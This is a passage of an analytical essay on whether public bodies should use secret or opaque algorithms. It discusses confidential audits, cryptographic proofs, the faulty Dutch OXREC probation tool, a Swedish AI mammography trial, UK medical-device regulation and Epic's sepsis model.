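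The evidence on credit scoring has changed quickly. Rudin cites a 2018 competition to predict loan defaults, in which readable models did as well as black boxes and one readable model won a prize. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) reports that the network TabPFN-3 beat logistic regression on all 14 credit-default datasets. Logistic regression is a plain linear model, the simplest readable kind, so a good additive model might have narrowed the gap.

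Clinical data seem to give the new networks less of an advantage. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling*, point out that medical tables are often small and noisy, with few predictors, which suits regression. Ebrahim (2026), in *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, simulated patients whose true risks were known and compared each model's predictions with those risks. The newest version of TabPFN did about as well as a form of logistic regression in 44 of 48 main scenarios and better in the other four, all of which had only 200 patients and a rare outcome. But in 1,000 randomly drawn designs, the three networks were clearly closer to the true risks in 25 to 38 per cent and clearly further away in none.

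Public bodies can therefore no longer safely assume that using a readable model loses no accuracy, even on tabular data. In medicine the loss usually looks small, and a buyer can measure it. Rudin proposed two rules that public bodies could adopt. The stricter would ban a black box wherever a readable model performs equally well. The milder would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. The milder rule fits the recent evidence better, because it shows the buyer how much accuracy the extra complexity adds.

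A supplier should have to try more than one readable method. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared such methods on 79 tables of data with yes-or-no outcomes and found that none consistently performed best.

### Scans, free text and language models

The argument is much weaker for images and text, where Hu and colleagues say machine learning is clearly superior. Unlike a column headed "age", a single pixel has no meaning on its own, so a list of points for each pixel in a photograph of a mole would be useless to a dermatologist. Christodoulou and colleagues left images out of their review, so its result is not evidence about a tool like DERM.

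Rudin thinks image models can be made partly readable. She describes a network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of its training images. It might match a head and a throat to those of a clay-coloured sparrow, then add up the similarities to reach its answer. Networks of this kind were about as accurate as the black boxes they were based on. A user can see which parts matched, which a saliency map does not show, but the measure of similarity still comes from a neural network that the user cannot follow.

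Language models, which the NHS now also buys, are even harder to replace with models that people can read. No points score can summarise a consultation or draft a letter, so a rule allowing only readable models would mean doing without language models. A hospital can sometimes use a black box for only one step. For example, an image model could measure a tumour, and a published score could combine the tumour's size with the patient's age and symptoms. The patient could then contest the score, although she would still need a radiologist to check the measurement.

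### Readable models can be secret or misleading

A rule that requires readable models does not require anyone to publish them. Rudin thinks, based on the documentation for COMPAS, that it would be readable if its owner released it. Eric Loomis, whose sentencing judge in Wisconsin had seen his COMPAS score, went to court partly because the model was secret. QRISK2 was readable, but it was kept secret until 2010.

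Suppliers also rely on secrecy to make money from simple models, since few customers would pay a licence fee for three rules they could easily copy. Rudin suggests paying the developer a lump sum and releasing the model to the public. Without an arrangement like this, a company has little reason to look for a readable model, even where one would work just as well.

Another worry is that people may stop checking a simple model because it looks trustworthy. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports randomised experiments with 3,800 participants. The models worked identically but varied in the number of inputs and in whether participants could see the workings. Participants who saw a clear model with few inputs were better at predicting what it would do, but no better at following it when they should have. Seeing the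 workings also made people worse at noticing and correcting the model's sizable mistakes. The paper attributes this to information overload, which is a different problem from misplaced trust but just as serious for a busy clinic.

The experiments tested people who were using a model to make predictions. The woman with the discharge letter is instead checking four facts about her own life, and she has all evening to do it. Readable models probably help her more than they help the nurse who has to act on forty scores before lunch.

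## The case for confidential inspection by independent auditors

Skin Analytics keeps DERM's model private, and no points score could do the same job. However, a company can show a model to an auditor without showing it to competitors. Some computer scientists and lawyers think this kind of inspection, with the right technical safeguards, would protect the public better than publishing code.

Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) argue in *Accountable Algorithms* that publishing source code is often neither sufficient nor necessary to show that a decision process is fair.

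### What published code leaves open

People who read source code can miss a great deal. Heartbleed was a flaw in widely used encryption software whose code anyone could read. Kroll and colleagues point out that it went unnoticed for two years, and that the best commercial tools for finding that type of error missed it too.

People also can't tell from a published rule whether the public body used it. A hospital could post one formula on its website and run another, by mistake or on purpose. Random draws are even harder to check. France's old admissions system, APB, drew lots as a last resort. In principle, an official could rerun such a draw until a favoured applicant won, and the published code would look the same.

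Kroll and colleagues want public bodies to prove "procedural regularity", which means applying the same rule to every decision. The body must fix the rule before it knows whose cases will come up, and anyone who has the rule and the inputs must be able to reproduce the result. If the process uses random numbers, nobody with an interest in the outcome may control them. A public body can prove all this to an auditor, and some of it to the public, while keeping the rule secret.

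Coglianese and Lehr (2019), in *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance*, reach a similar conclusion from American law. They distinguish "fishbowl transparency", which lets the public see what government is doing, from "reasoned transparency", which requires government to give adequate reasons for what it does. They argue that neither requires total openness, and that agencies can lawfully use machine learning that is hard to explain. An agency could give reasons by stating what the tool predicts, which data it uses and how well it performed in tests. An auditor could then check these statements.

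Reasons like these justify using the tool, but a patient who leaves the urgent pathway may want to know why she got a low score. She cannot find out from an inspection unless the auditor looks at her case or the model is readable.

### Sealing a model and proving its use

A cryptographic commitment works like a sealed envelope on public display. Suppose a supplier wants to fix the version of a triage model that a hospital will use from January. It combines the model file with a long random number, r, and puts both through a hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any size into a short string of characters:

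fingerprint = H(model file, r)

The supplier publishes the fingerprint and keeps the file and the random number r secret. Changing a single weight would produce a completely different fingerprint, and with a good hash function nobody has a practical way to make a second file with the same fingerprint. Without r, a competitor who suspected that the model was a four-item points score could hash every plausible score until one matched.

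If a patient later disputes her result, the supplier gives an auditor the file and r. The auditor recalculates the fingerprint, compares it with the published one, and runs the patient's data through the file to check whether it produces the same score.

A zero-knowledge proof does this without anyone handing over the file. It is a calculation that shows a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Here the supplier would prove this statement: "I have a model file and a number r that produce the published fingerprint, and this model gives this patient's data a score of 0.31." The patient, or a charity acting for her, could check the proof with free software.

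In a simple version, the checker sends the supplier random challenges. A supplier with the right file can answer all of them, but a cheat has only a one-in-two chance with each, and so a less than one-in-a-million chance of getting through 20. Other versions derive the challenges from the supplier's earlier messages, so the supplier can produce a proof once and anyone can check it later. Producing a proof takes far more computing than running the model, which hardly matters for a points score but can be a serious expense for a network with billions of weights.

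Kroll and colleagues apply their methods to the US diversity visa lottery, where applicants would otherwise have to trust that officials had not rerun the draw. They acknowledge that procedural regularity does not make a rule good. A hospital could prove that it had applied the same harmful formula to every patient. It could also prove that it had calculated the score of the widow in the earlier example correctly, even though her record wrongly listed her husband as alive.

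In *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, a reply to Kroll and colleagues, Kim (2017) argues that constraints set in advance by designers cannot guarantee a fair outcome, because the causes of bias often lie in society and not in the code. Suppose a model predicts illness from past spending on care, and one group has always found it harder to see a doctor. The model will underestimate that group's needs even if it never uses group membership and treats every record identically. To detect this, an auditor would have to compare the model's predictions with how ill people actually were.

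### What an auditor can do with queries alone

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that query access should be the minimum for any audit, because it produces evidence about the specific system being audited. Query access works for any kind of model and exposes less of the supplier's property than stronger forms of access. It also lets auditors test a system before anyone relies on it. An auditor can run thousands of cases through a program to see how it would behave in use, whereas a job interviewer might behave differently when researchers are watching.

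Confidential inspection depends on the auditor testing the same version that the hospital runs. If the supplier hosts the system on its own computers, the auditor may have to rely on the supplier's assurance that the versions match. A published digital fingerprint of the software would help, provided that the auditor could also confirm which file was running.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that rigorous auditors need inside access, meaning permission to examine the code, weights, training data and development records. With the weights, auditors can search more effectively for inputs that make the model fail, and can study its internal calculations. With the development records, they can see how the makers built and tested the model, and can choose their own tests accordingly.

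Anything an auditor can do with queries is also possible with inside access. The difference matters most for rare faults. Suppose that a triage program gives the wrong answer for 1 in every 5,000 possible combinations of inputs, and that an auditor tries combinations at random. Each test has a 0.9998 chance of missing the fault, so the chance that n tests find it is

1 − 0.9998^n

With 1,000 tests, the chance is about 18 per cent. The auditor would need about 15,000 to raise it to 95 per cent. A computer may run that many quickly, but the auditor also has to recognise a wrong answer. If a doctor must work out the right answer to each case by hand, even 1,000 tests are a lot of work.

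Reading the code can greatly shorten the search. Suppose the program uses an age from 41 to 90 and one of 100 referral codes, giving 5,000 combinations. It should add a point for everyone aged 65 or over, but for one referral code the programmer typed "over 65", so 65-year-olds with that code do not receive the point. An auditor reading the code might spot the mistake straight away. Even an auditor who overlooked it would see that the rules change around 65, and could test the ages 64, 65 and 66 with every referral code. Those 300 tests are certain to include the faulty combination.

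A neural network has no single line of code where an auditor could find a fault. But an auditor who has the weights can calculate which small changes to an image would alter the output most, and use them to search for errors. The auditor can also use gaps in the training data to decide which patients to test first. Neither method is guaranteed to find every fault, because the number of possible photographs is practically endless.

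Suppliers can let auditors examine a model's code, weights and data without letting copies of the model leave their control. The auditors sign a confidentiality agreement and run their tests in a secure room, on a computer that holds this material and has no internet connection. Before they take notes or results away, someone checks that these do not reveal the model or identify a patient. Researchers already use NHS patient records in secure computer environments under similar rules. The same arrangement could give auditors access to training data that cannot be published, such as the records behind QR4, if the licences allowed it.

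### An audit of a Dutch probation tool

In 2025, Dutch justice inspectors with inside access audited the tools that probation officers use to predict reoffending. They published their findings in *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("High-risk use of algorithms", 2026). The main tool is OXREC, which researchers at the University of Oxford developed from the records of Swedish prisoners. It uses 13 facts about a person, such as age, income and drug use, to estimate their chance of reoffending, and labels the risk low, medium or high. Probation officers used it about 43,500 times a year and could include the results in their advice to prosecutors and judges.

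OXREC is not a black box in the strict sense. It is a regression model, much like QRISK3, and its developers had published the formula. But the probation service ran its own software version of the formula, and the inspectors read the source code, the design documents and the record of past changes. They found three faults that had been there since the service started using the tool in 2018:

- The software used the formula for prisoners on people who were not in prison, and the other way round.
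- It treated prisoners who had served less than six months as if they had not been in prison.
- It gave drug problems a weight of 0.512 in predictions of general reoffending, where the published weight was 0.571.

The service had also left out serious mental illness because it had no data on the condition when it tested the tool. The software therefore calculated every patient's risk as if they had no serious mental illness, which underestimated the risk for those who did.

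OXREC has few enough inputs that the inspectors could measure the damage by running every possible combination, more than 2.9 million, through both the correct formula and the service's version. For general reoffending, the service's version put 14.4 per cent of combinations in too low a risk category and 6.7 per cent in too high a category. For violent reoffending, it put about 6 per cent in the wrong category. The inspectors use these figures as estimates for real cases, but the simulation counted each combination equally and real offenders are not spread evenly across them, so the true share of people in the wrong category could be higher or lower.

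Query access would have been enough to show that something was wrong. The predicted probabilities were almost always incorrect, so anyone who entered a few cases and compared the results with the published formula would have noticed. Apparently nobody did this in seven years. Probation officers could not see the weights on their screens, and the service had too few software tests to catch the faults.

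Reading the code mattered more for the repair. The first two faults cancelled each other out for prisoners who had served less than six months. The software wrongly counted them as people outside prison, then used the prisoners' formula on them because it had swapped the two formulas. Queries about this group would not have revealed either fault. If programmers had corrected only the swap, the software would have started using the wrong formula for these prisoners.

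Outsiders had found a different problem without seeing the code. In 2020 the law professor Gijs van Dijck criticised OXREC for using a neighbourhood score, which he said could lead to ethnic profiling. The service decided that there was no discrimination and, according to the inspectors, took no steps to measure or prevent it over the next five years.

The service responded faster to the inspectors, who told its leaders about their first findings in July 2025. According to *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), the Dutch justice ministry's response to the inspectors' report, the service corrected the swapped formulas that autumn. It stopped using OXREC on 12 February 2026, the date of the ministry's response, and promised to check all of the software before using the tool again. In the meantime, staff would rely on their own structured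 judgement, with measures such as review by a colleague. The service also commissioned the privacy assessment that the law had already required.

The audit came too late to establish who had suffered. The ministry says that nobody can reconstruct whether a correct score would have changed an officer's advice, let alone a sentence. DutchNews.nl's *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026) reports that the service's director told a television programme she could not rule out that the tool had led to early releases or longer sentences, but thought it very unlikely. In a written reply to the Dutch parliament in March, published in the Tweede Kamer's *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen* (2026), the government said that it knew of no case in which the tool had demonstrably led to an unfairly harsh punishment. The lack of known cases is weak evidence that the tool did no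 harm, since nobody can reconstruct what officers would have advised with correct scores.

### Who chooses the auditor

A supplier that hires its own auditor can pick a lenient one, and an auditor who wants the next contract has a reason to be lenient. A hospital that has already bought and announced a tool may not want an audit to find faults in it. A regulator could avoid some of these conflicts of interest by choosing the auditor and charging the supplier a fixed fee. The buyer would still need a contract that gives it the right to an audit, preferably before it pays.

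One advantage of national audit offices is that they choose what to examine. The Netherlands Court of Audit used a risk analysis to select nine algorithms from across government, some simple and some complex, for *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022). It assessed them against basic requirements that it had written the year before because the government had none. Three met all the requirements. The other six exposed the government to risks including poor control over performance, bias, data leaks and unauthorised access, according to the court's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022). The minister responsible for digital government said she would work with the agencies to fix the shortcomings.

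Auditors of this kind can examine only a small share of the systems governments use. In October 2024 the same office counted 433 AI systems that the Dutch government was using or had tested, and about half had no proper risk assessment, according to DutchNews.nl's *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024). The auditors may also have had an easier task than an inspector of DERM would. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Understanding algorithms* (2021) noted that the algorithms in that earlier audit were not black boxes, though it warned that government could become dependent on suppliers and their proprietary rights.

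The probation inspectors were formally less independent, since they belong to the justice ministry, which is also responsible for probation policy, but they still published a damning report. Their access to the code and freedom to publish seem to have mattered more than their position in the ministry, although this is only one case.

### Secret models and public findings

Auditors can publish their findings even when their access is confidential. The probation inspectors published the wrong weight alongside the correct one, which was easy because the formula was already public. An auditor of a proprietary model could leave out the weights and still report which version it examined, how much access it had, which tests it ran, how often the tool failed and for whom, and whether the supplier had fixed the faults.

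An audit can make matters worse if its findings are also kept secret. Bloch-Wehba's *Access to Algorithms* describes how American governments often refuse requests for information about automated systems by saying it is proprietary. A secret audit would give officials a second excuse, that an expert had already checked the system. Bloch-Wehba argues that scholars have neglected the laws that give the public access to government information. Those laws could at least help people obtain the audit report. People in a legal dispute may also need a court to examine the model in confidence, because a general audit does not decide their case.

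Another weakness is that an audit covers only one version of a model, and the supplier might change it the following week. A new fingerprint would show that the file had changed, but not whether the supplier had corrected a typing error or retrained the whole model. Someone would have to rerun the old tests and decide whether the change needed new ones. Kroll and colleagues warn that if a system learns from every case it processes, any disclosure about it is out of date as soon as it appears, and an audit report has the same problem.

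Auditors need to check the installed software as well as the model. OXREC's developers tested the formula on 15,401 Dutch people before the service adopted it, and adjusted it because it overestimated their risk. The service then made three errors when it coded the formula into its software. An auditor who had read only the validation study would have missed them.

The public would still have to trust the auditor's competence and honesty. Zero-knowledge proofs can replace trust on whether a supplier used the sealed model, because anyone can check them, but they cannot show that the auditor ran the right tests. Publishing the test methods would let outside experts judge that, and a second auditor could repeat the tests in the secure room.

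How much confidential inspection can do for the people affected depends on what the tool decides. Patients assessed by a skin-cancer model mainly need to know that it rarely misses a melanoma, and a competent auditor can check that for them. An auditor can do less for benefit claimants. Even if the auditor confirmed that a program worked exactly as the agency intended, claimants would still be subject to rules they could not read.

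## The case for judging an algorithm by its measured results

The most direct way to find out whether a cancer model catches cancers is to use it on patients and count how many it catches. Reading every line of its code doesn't settle that question. Some philosophers and doctors think a public body may rely on a tool that nobody can explain, provided that careful tests show patients do at least as well with it.

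### Medicines that work for unknown reasons

The philosopher Alex John London made this case in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still give lithium to people with bipolar disorder without being sure why it steadies their mood. They trust both drugs because of their results in patients. *“Just” accuracy?*, a paper on sharing out medical resources, quotes London's remark that "atheoretic, associationist, and opaque" decisions are commonplace in medicine. He means that doctors often act on an observed link without a theory of what causes it.

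A convincing theory can also be wrong. In the 1980s many heart-attack survivors took drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats. Any doctor could follow the reasoning, which was that irregular heartbeats often came before sudden death, so suppressing them should prevent some of those deaths. When American researchers tested the drugs in a randomised trial, more patients died on them than on dummy pills.

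According to *Diffused responsibility*, London thinks that people who demand explainable machines may mistakenly believe that doctors' decisions are more consistent or easier to explain. A dermatologist who says that a mole looks wrong is drawing on thousands of moles she has seen before, but she could not write down how much weight she gave to its colour or edges.

Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam reached a similar conclusion in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021). They discuss saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a chest X-ray that most influenced the model. The brightest patch may cover both infected lung and the edge of the heart. Doctors are likely to assume that the model used whichever of the two they would have used, so the map can make a wrong answer more persuasive. The researchers advise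 against requiring explanations for clinical use, though they think explanations can help developers find faults in a model as a whole. They think thorough testing on many different groups of patients protects people better.

Rudin proposes interpretable models instead, but these are hard to build for medical scans, so the realistic choice is often between a well-tested black box and no software.

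### The Swedish mammography trial

The best example so far of a black box that passed a serious test comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, software scored each examination for risk. One radiologist read the examinations with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

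Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result, either before the next round or within two years of the last one.

| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers that screening detected | 80.5% | 73.8% |
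| Share of women without cancer who got a clear result | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The AI group had 12 per cent fewer interval cancers, but this could be chance, because the margin of error runs from 35 per cent fewer to 18 per cent more. The researchers had decided in advance that AI would pass if they could rule out an increase of 20 per cent, and it passed narrowly. The difference in detection was statistically significant.

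The detection figures need some care. Researchers calculate them like this:

share detected = found at screening / (found at screening + interval cancers)

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other. Combined with the two percentages, these counts imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it. That is 76 more cancers found at screening, but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other 65 or so would probably have been found in a later round, so those women were diagnosed earlier. Others might have grown too slowly ever to do harm, in which case those women had treatment they did not need. Comparing deaths in the two groups could show how much the extra detection helped, but it would take many more years.

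The result is impressive even on a cautious reading. Lund University says radiologists' reading work fell by 44 per cent, so the programme did at least about as well with far less of these scarce specialists' time. Nobody could have learned this from the software's weights. But the trial measured radiologists and software working together, so it is weaker evidence for a tool like DERM that can redirect patients without a doctor.

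### Who owns the software and who paid for the trial

The trial used ScreenPoint Medical's Transpara software. The radiology news site AuntMinnie names Insight Partners and Siemens Healthineers as existing investors in the company (*ScreenPoint Medical raises $16M for breast AI expansion*). ScreenPoint Medical says users in more than 30 countries have run over 12 million mammograms through its products.

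*Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* outlines how an earlier version of Transpara works. The software first evens out differences between makes of scanner, then uses two neural networks to look for calcium deposits and soft-tissue lesions. It scores each suspicious region from 1 to 100 and the whole examination from 1 to 10. A radiologist can learn from the paper what the software looks for, but ScreenPoint has not published the networks' weights, so an outsider cannot run Transpara without the company's cooperation.

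Suppliers argue that this secrecy protects the incentive to produce good evidence. A company may spend years and many millions developing a model, testing it and getting it through regulation. If it then had to publish the weights, a competitor could quickly copy them and undercut it, and the next company would not bother with the tests. ABHI (2026), the trade body for British health-technology companies, makes the related complaint, in its evidence to the UK's national commission on healthcare AI, that companies that fail to invest in compliance and clinical evaluation put responsible competitors at a commercial disadvantage. This is a good argument for enforcing the rules on everyone, but it does not show that models need to be secret.

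The mammography trial supports the suppliers' argument less than one might expect. Gommers and colleagues list its funders as the Swedish Cancer Society, a confederation of regional cancer centres and the Swedish government, but not ScreenPoint. In the United States, the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute, a research funder, is paying for a $16 million randomised trial of the same software, according to AuntMinnie's *ScreenPoint’s AI software to be tested in $16M trial*. ScreenPoint still had to build a product worth testing, and its investors presumably expected some protection from copying. But when taxpayers and charities pay for the decisive evidence, a health service has a strong claim to see all of it, and could reasonably ask for an auditor to examine the software's inner workings as well.

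London and Ghassemi's group defend a public body's use of models that are too complex to follow, but their arguments give no reason to conceal a model that others could examine. Lithium's mechanism is poorly understood, and nobody is hiding it. Drug companies publish their molecules in patents, and in return can stop competitors from copying them for about 20 years. A trade secret has no such time limit and doesn't require the supplier to disclose anything to the public.

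### Software that changes after the trial

A box of lithium tablets lists the ingredient and the dose, which will be the same next year, but software can change from one version to the next. ScreenPoint released version 2.1 of Transpara for clinical use in December 2024, two years after the last woman joined the Swedish trial, so the trial cannot have tested it.

In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms*, Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of an update by running versions 1.7 and 2.1 on 117,709 old examinations from Norway. For 937 women, the examination had preceded or led to a cancer diagnosis. The new version was better overall. It gave the top score of 10 to 93.5 per cent of the cancers found by screening, compared with 87.1 per cent for the old one. The share of interval cancers given the top score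 hardly changed.

These averages hide many changes in individual scores. If Norway had adopted the Swedish method, in which only examinations that score 10 go to a second radiologist, the update would have given a second radiologist to 81 cancers that had lacked one and taken the second radiologist away from 35 that had had one. It would also have sent 642 more examinations to two radiologists. Most hospitals would accept that exchange, but they would want to know about it before installing the update. Even Larsen and colleagues had to rely on the company to learn what had changed in the training data.

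An unchanged tool can also fail when another hospital adopts it, as American hospitals found with Epic's sepsis-detection model. Drugs sometimes work less well in a new population too, but the human body varies less than hospital computer systems do. Even the mammography result needs confirming before the NHS relies on it, because Sweden invites women to screening every 18 to 24 months and the UK every three years.

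A test can also measure the wrong thing. In the 1990s American researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die. One model learned that asthma lowered the risk. Rich Caruana, who had worked on the project, explained in a 2015 paper with colleagues that patients with asthma had died less often in the records because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the prediction to decide who could go home would have put those patients in danger. The model would still have scored well on accuracy, but the researchers noticed the problem because they could read its rules.

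London could reply that the hospital should have tested the model in its intended job. A randomised trial of sending low-scoring patients home would have exposed the fault, but only after patients with asthma had come to harm. Someone should therefore read the model before the trial starts, if it can be read.

### Decisions with no agreed right answer

A biopsy can settle whether a woman has breast cancer, but no test can settle whether a hospital should operate first on the patient in most pain or on the one who has waited longest. Analysts could measure how much pain each ordering prevents and how long people wait under it. The public body would still have to choose between them, and the people in the queue have good reason to ask what it chose.

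*“Just” accuracy?* argues that procedural fairness requires explainable systems when AI helps to allocate medical resources. A liver that goes to one patient cannot go to another. A patient far down the list may accept that the ranking saves the most years of life overall and still think it wrong to rank people that way. She can make that objection only if she knows what the ranking is designed to achieve.

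It is less clear whether to judge an algorithm by its measured results when it informs decisions to stop treatment. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* says that disputes with families often arise because doctors have not been open about the reason for stopping, which may be that treatment cannot work or that it costs too much. A black box is poorly suited to these conversations. The paper adds that a much more accurate forecast of whether a patient will recover might make up for this, since a clear explanation of a wrong forecast does little to help the family.

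Benefit decisions often have a right answer in law. A public body can therefore test a benefits program on sample cases that independent experts have already decided, as Citron recommends. This would catch many mistakes, but even a program that decides 99 per cent of cases correctly gets the other 1 per cent wrong, and those claimants need to see which rule it applied to them.

### What device approval and NICE examine

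Software with a medical purpose counts as a medical device in the UK, and its maker needs a UKCA mark or a European CE mark to sell it in Great Britain. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) enforces the Medical Devices Regulations 2002. According to *The current position of the MHRA on regulating software and AI*, by the law firm Taylor Wessing, these cover everything from clinical investigation to a formal assessment of whether the device conforms to the rules, and they require the maker to reduce risks and have a quality management system.

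How closely a device is checked depends on its risk class. For most devices above Class I, the lowest class, an independent organisation called an approved body examines the maker's technical documents. Makers of Class I devices usually declare compliance themselves. Great Britain also accepts CE-marked devices without additional checks until June 2030, according to the UK government's *COM 2025 1023 EU MDR EU IVDR Explanatory Memorandum*. The government consulted in early 2026 on accepting them indefinitely.

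Approval means that a device is acceptably safe and works as its maker says. It does not mean that patients do better with the device than without it, and a maker can often get approval without a randomised trial. NICE comes closer to London's standard. It asks how a product compares with current care and whether it is worth the money, and it publishes its reasons. An independent academic group reviews the evidence, including unpublished data from the company, and a committee then decides what to recommend. The reviewers do not normally examine code or weights. NICE also assesses only some products, and it may recommend one before the evidence is complete, as it did with DERM.

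Much of the evidence stays private. The maker's technical file and the approved body's assessment are confidential, and NICE blacks out figures that a company has marked as commercially sensitive. A British GP can see that a tool carries a mark but often cannot find the test results behind it. This is a serious gap, because the argument for tolerating a secret model depends on having results to look at. In 2023 American regulators went further for some clinical software and wrote rules on what its makers must tell users.

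### Tools that escape the checks

Some of the newest tools are in the lowest device class. TORTUS, which uses a language model to listen to consultations, is self-declared Class I, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report*. Other products of this kind are not devices at all. MHRA guidance quoted in HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* excludes software that only transcribes or summarises consultations, drafts letters or suggests codes for a clinician to review. A summary that leaves out a drug allergy can still harm a patient, particularly if the reviewing clinician is in a hurry.

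Software that sorts whole populations may also fall outside the rules for medical devices. BCS's *MHRA call for evidence*, from the professional body for computing, gives the example of models that divide patients into risk groups, which may not qualify as devices even though they influence clinical decisions. Programs that decide benefits or advise probation officers have no medical purpose, so these rules do not cover them. No regulator had to approve OXREC, the Dutch reoffending tool, before probation officers began using a faulty copy of it.

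The government is rewriting the medical device rules, and critics think the draft has a large gap. HSJ (2026), a trade journal for NHS managers, reported in May that software which diagnoses a condition could face more scrutiny than software which treats one. A company could then certify its own chatbot for people with severe mental illness, in the same category as a walking stick. The draft would also let a maker plan future updates, but an approved body would have to approve the plan before the maker carried them out. In *MHRA publishes draft amendment to the UK Medical Devices Regulations*, Latham & Watkins expects the rules to take effect in June 2027 if Parliament agrees.

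### The National Commission's proposals

In September 2025 the MHRA set up an independent National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which reported a year later after gathering evidence from more than 12,000 people. The MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) describes workshops that the Health Foundation, a charity, held with 78 members of the public. The participants put accuracy first and treated human oversight as a critical condition. London would agree about accuracy but might worry about human oversight if the overseer is less accurate than the tool.

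The Commission accepts that one test before launch is not enough. It wants the MHRA to authorise new models in stages, so that a model would start under close supervision and be used more widely if it performed well. Monitoring would continue for as long as the NHS used the product. HTN reports that the Commission also wants fines for makers that break the law and more regular performance reports, and thinks some self-declared Class I products need more oversight before anyone uses them.

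On transparency, the Commission recommends that anyone be able to search for safety information about a particular AI device, including harmful incidents, and that patients know when AI plays a part in their care. These headline proposals concern evidence and safety records, and would not require a company to publish its code or weights. The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October 2026, according to the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), but most still need rules, money or staff. Jennifer Dixon, the Health Foundation's chief executive, said the real test would be whether the NHS has the capacity and skills to monitor these tools.

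Incident reports alone will not be enough to identify a faulty algorithm, so someone has to count its errors across many cases. ABHI notes that traditional enforcement looks for tangible failures, whereas misleading software does harm indirectly. Radiologists miss cancers too, so a single missed cancer does not show that a model is faulty.

A single clinic would struggle to detect a bad update from its own results. If it screened 10,000 women a year with AI, it would expect about 16 interval cancers at the Swedish rate, and chance alone would typically move that number up or down by four. An update that caused 20 per cent more interval cancers would add only three, which the clinic would attribute to chance. Among a million women, the expected number is 1,550 and chance typically moves it by about 40, so an extra 310 would be unmistakable. The NHS could therefore detect a bad update if its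 clinics recorded which version read each scan and pooled their results, though it would still have to wait two or three years for the missed cancers to appear.

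## Whether secrecy has hidden errors that outsiders would have found

Campaigners for openness often cite scandals in which a closed system harmed people, and they are sometimes right that outsiders would have caught the fault sooner if they could have looked inside. But people have found several of the best-known faults without seeing any code, by comparing a system's outputs with what later happened to patients. One of the most serious faults in an NHS algorithm was in a formula that anyone could look up.

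### Epic's sepsis alarm

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the patient's own organs. Early antibiotics save lives, so hospitals want to detect it early. The American company Epic, which sells electronic record systems, built a model that recalculated each patient's risk every 15 minutes and alerted staff when the risk passed a threshold. Hundreds of hospitals used it. Epic told its customers that the model's AUC was between 0.76 and 0.83, but it published neither the model nor the tests behind those figures.

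In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an external validation of Epic's sepsis model. They used patient records to identify who had developed sepsis during 38,455 stays at their own hospital, then compared the results with Epic's scores. The AUC was only 0.63. At the threshold they examined, the model raised an alert in 6,971 stays, and 843 of those patients had sepsis. It missed another 1,709 patients with sepsis, about two-thirds of the total. Most of the 843 had received timely antibiotics anyway, so the alerts identified only 183 patients whose treatment was late.

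Epic objected that hospitals are supposed to tune the threshold before using the model. Tuning would have changed the balance between missed cases and false alarms, but it could not have raised the AUC, because the AUC does not depend on any threshold.

The Michigan team did this with scores that any customer could see and records that every hospital keeps, so hundreds of other hospitals could have done the same. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that health systems commonly adopt such tools without testing them on their own patients.

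Secrecy was more of an obstacle to finding out why the model did badly. The health news site STAT reported that one of the model's inputs was whether a doctor had ordered antibiotics. A score that jumps after a doctor has started treating sepsis looks accurate in a test but gives no useful warning. In 2024 another Michigan team found that the model did no better than chance once they excluded scores produced after doctors had begun to suspect sepsis. Choices about which scores to count help to explain why results for the first version were so inconsistent. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83. The model was a form of logistic regression, so a doctor who had seen the list of inputs could quickly have questioned the use of antibiotic orders.

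Epic overhauled the model in 2022. STAT reported that the new version relied less on antibiotic orders and used a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins, and that Epic advised hospitals to train it on their own data before using it. The new version performs much better, with an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92 in the multicentre validation, which covered 227,091 stays in four American health systems. It still produced many false alarms, and its performance varied a lot between institutions, so a hospital cannot safely rely on another hospital's test.

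### A score that predicted cost

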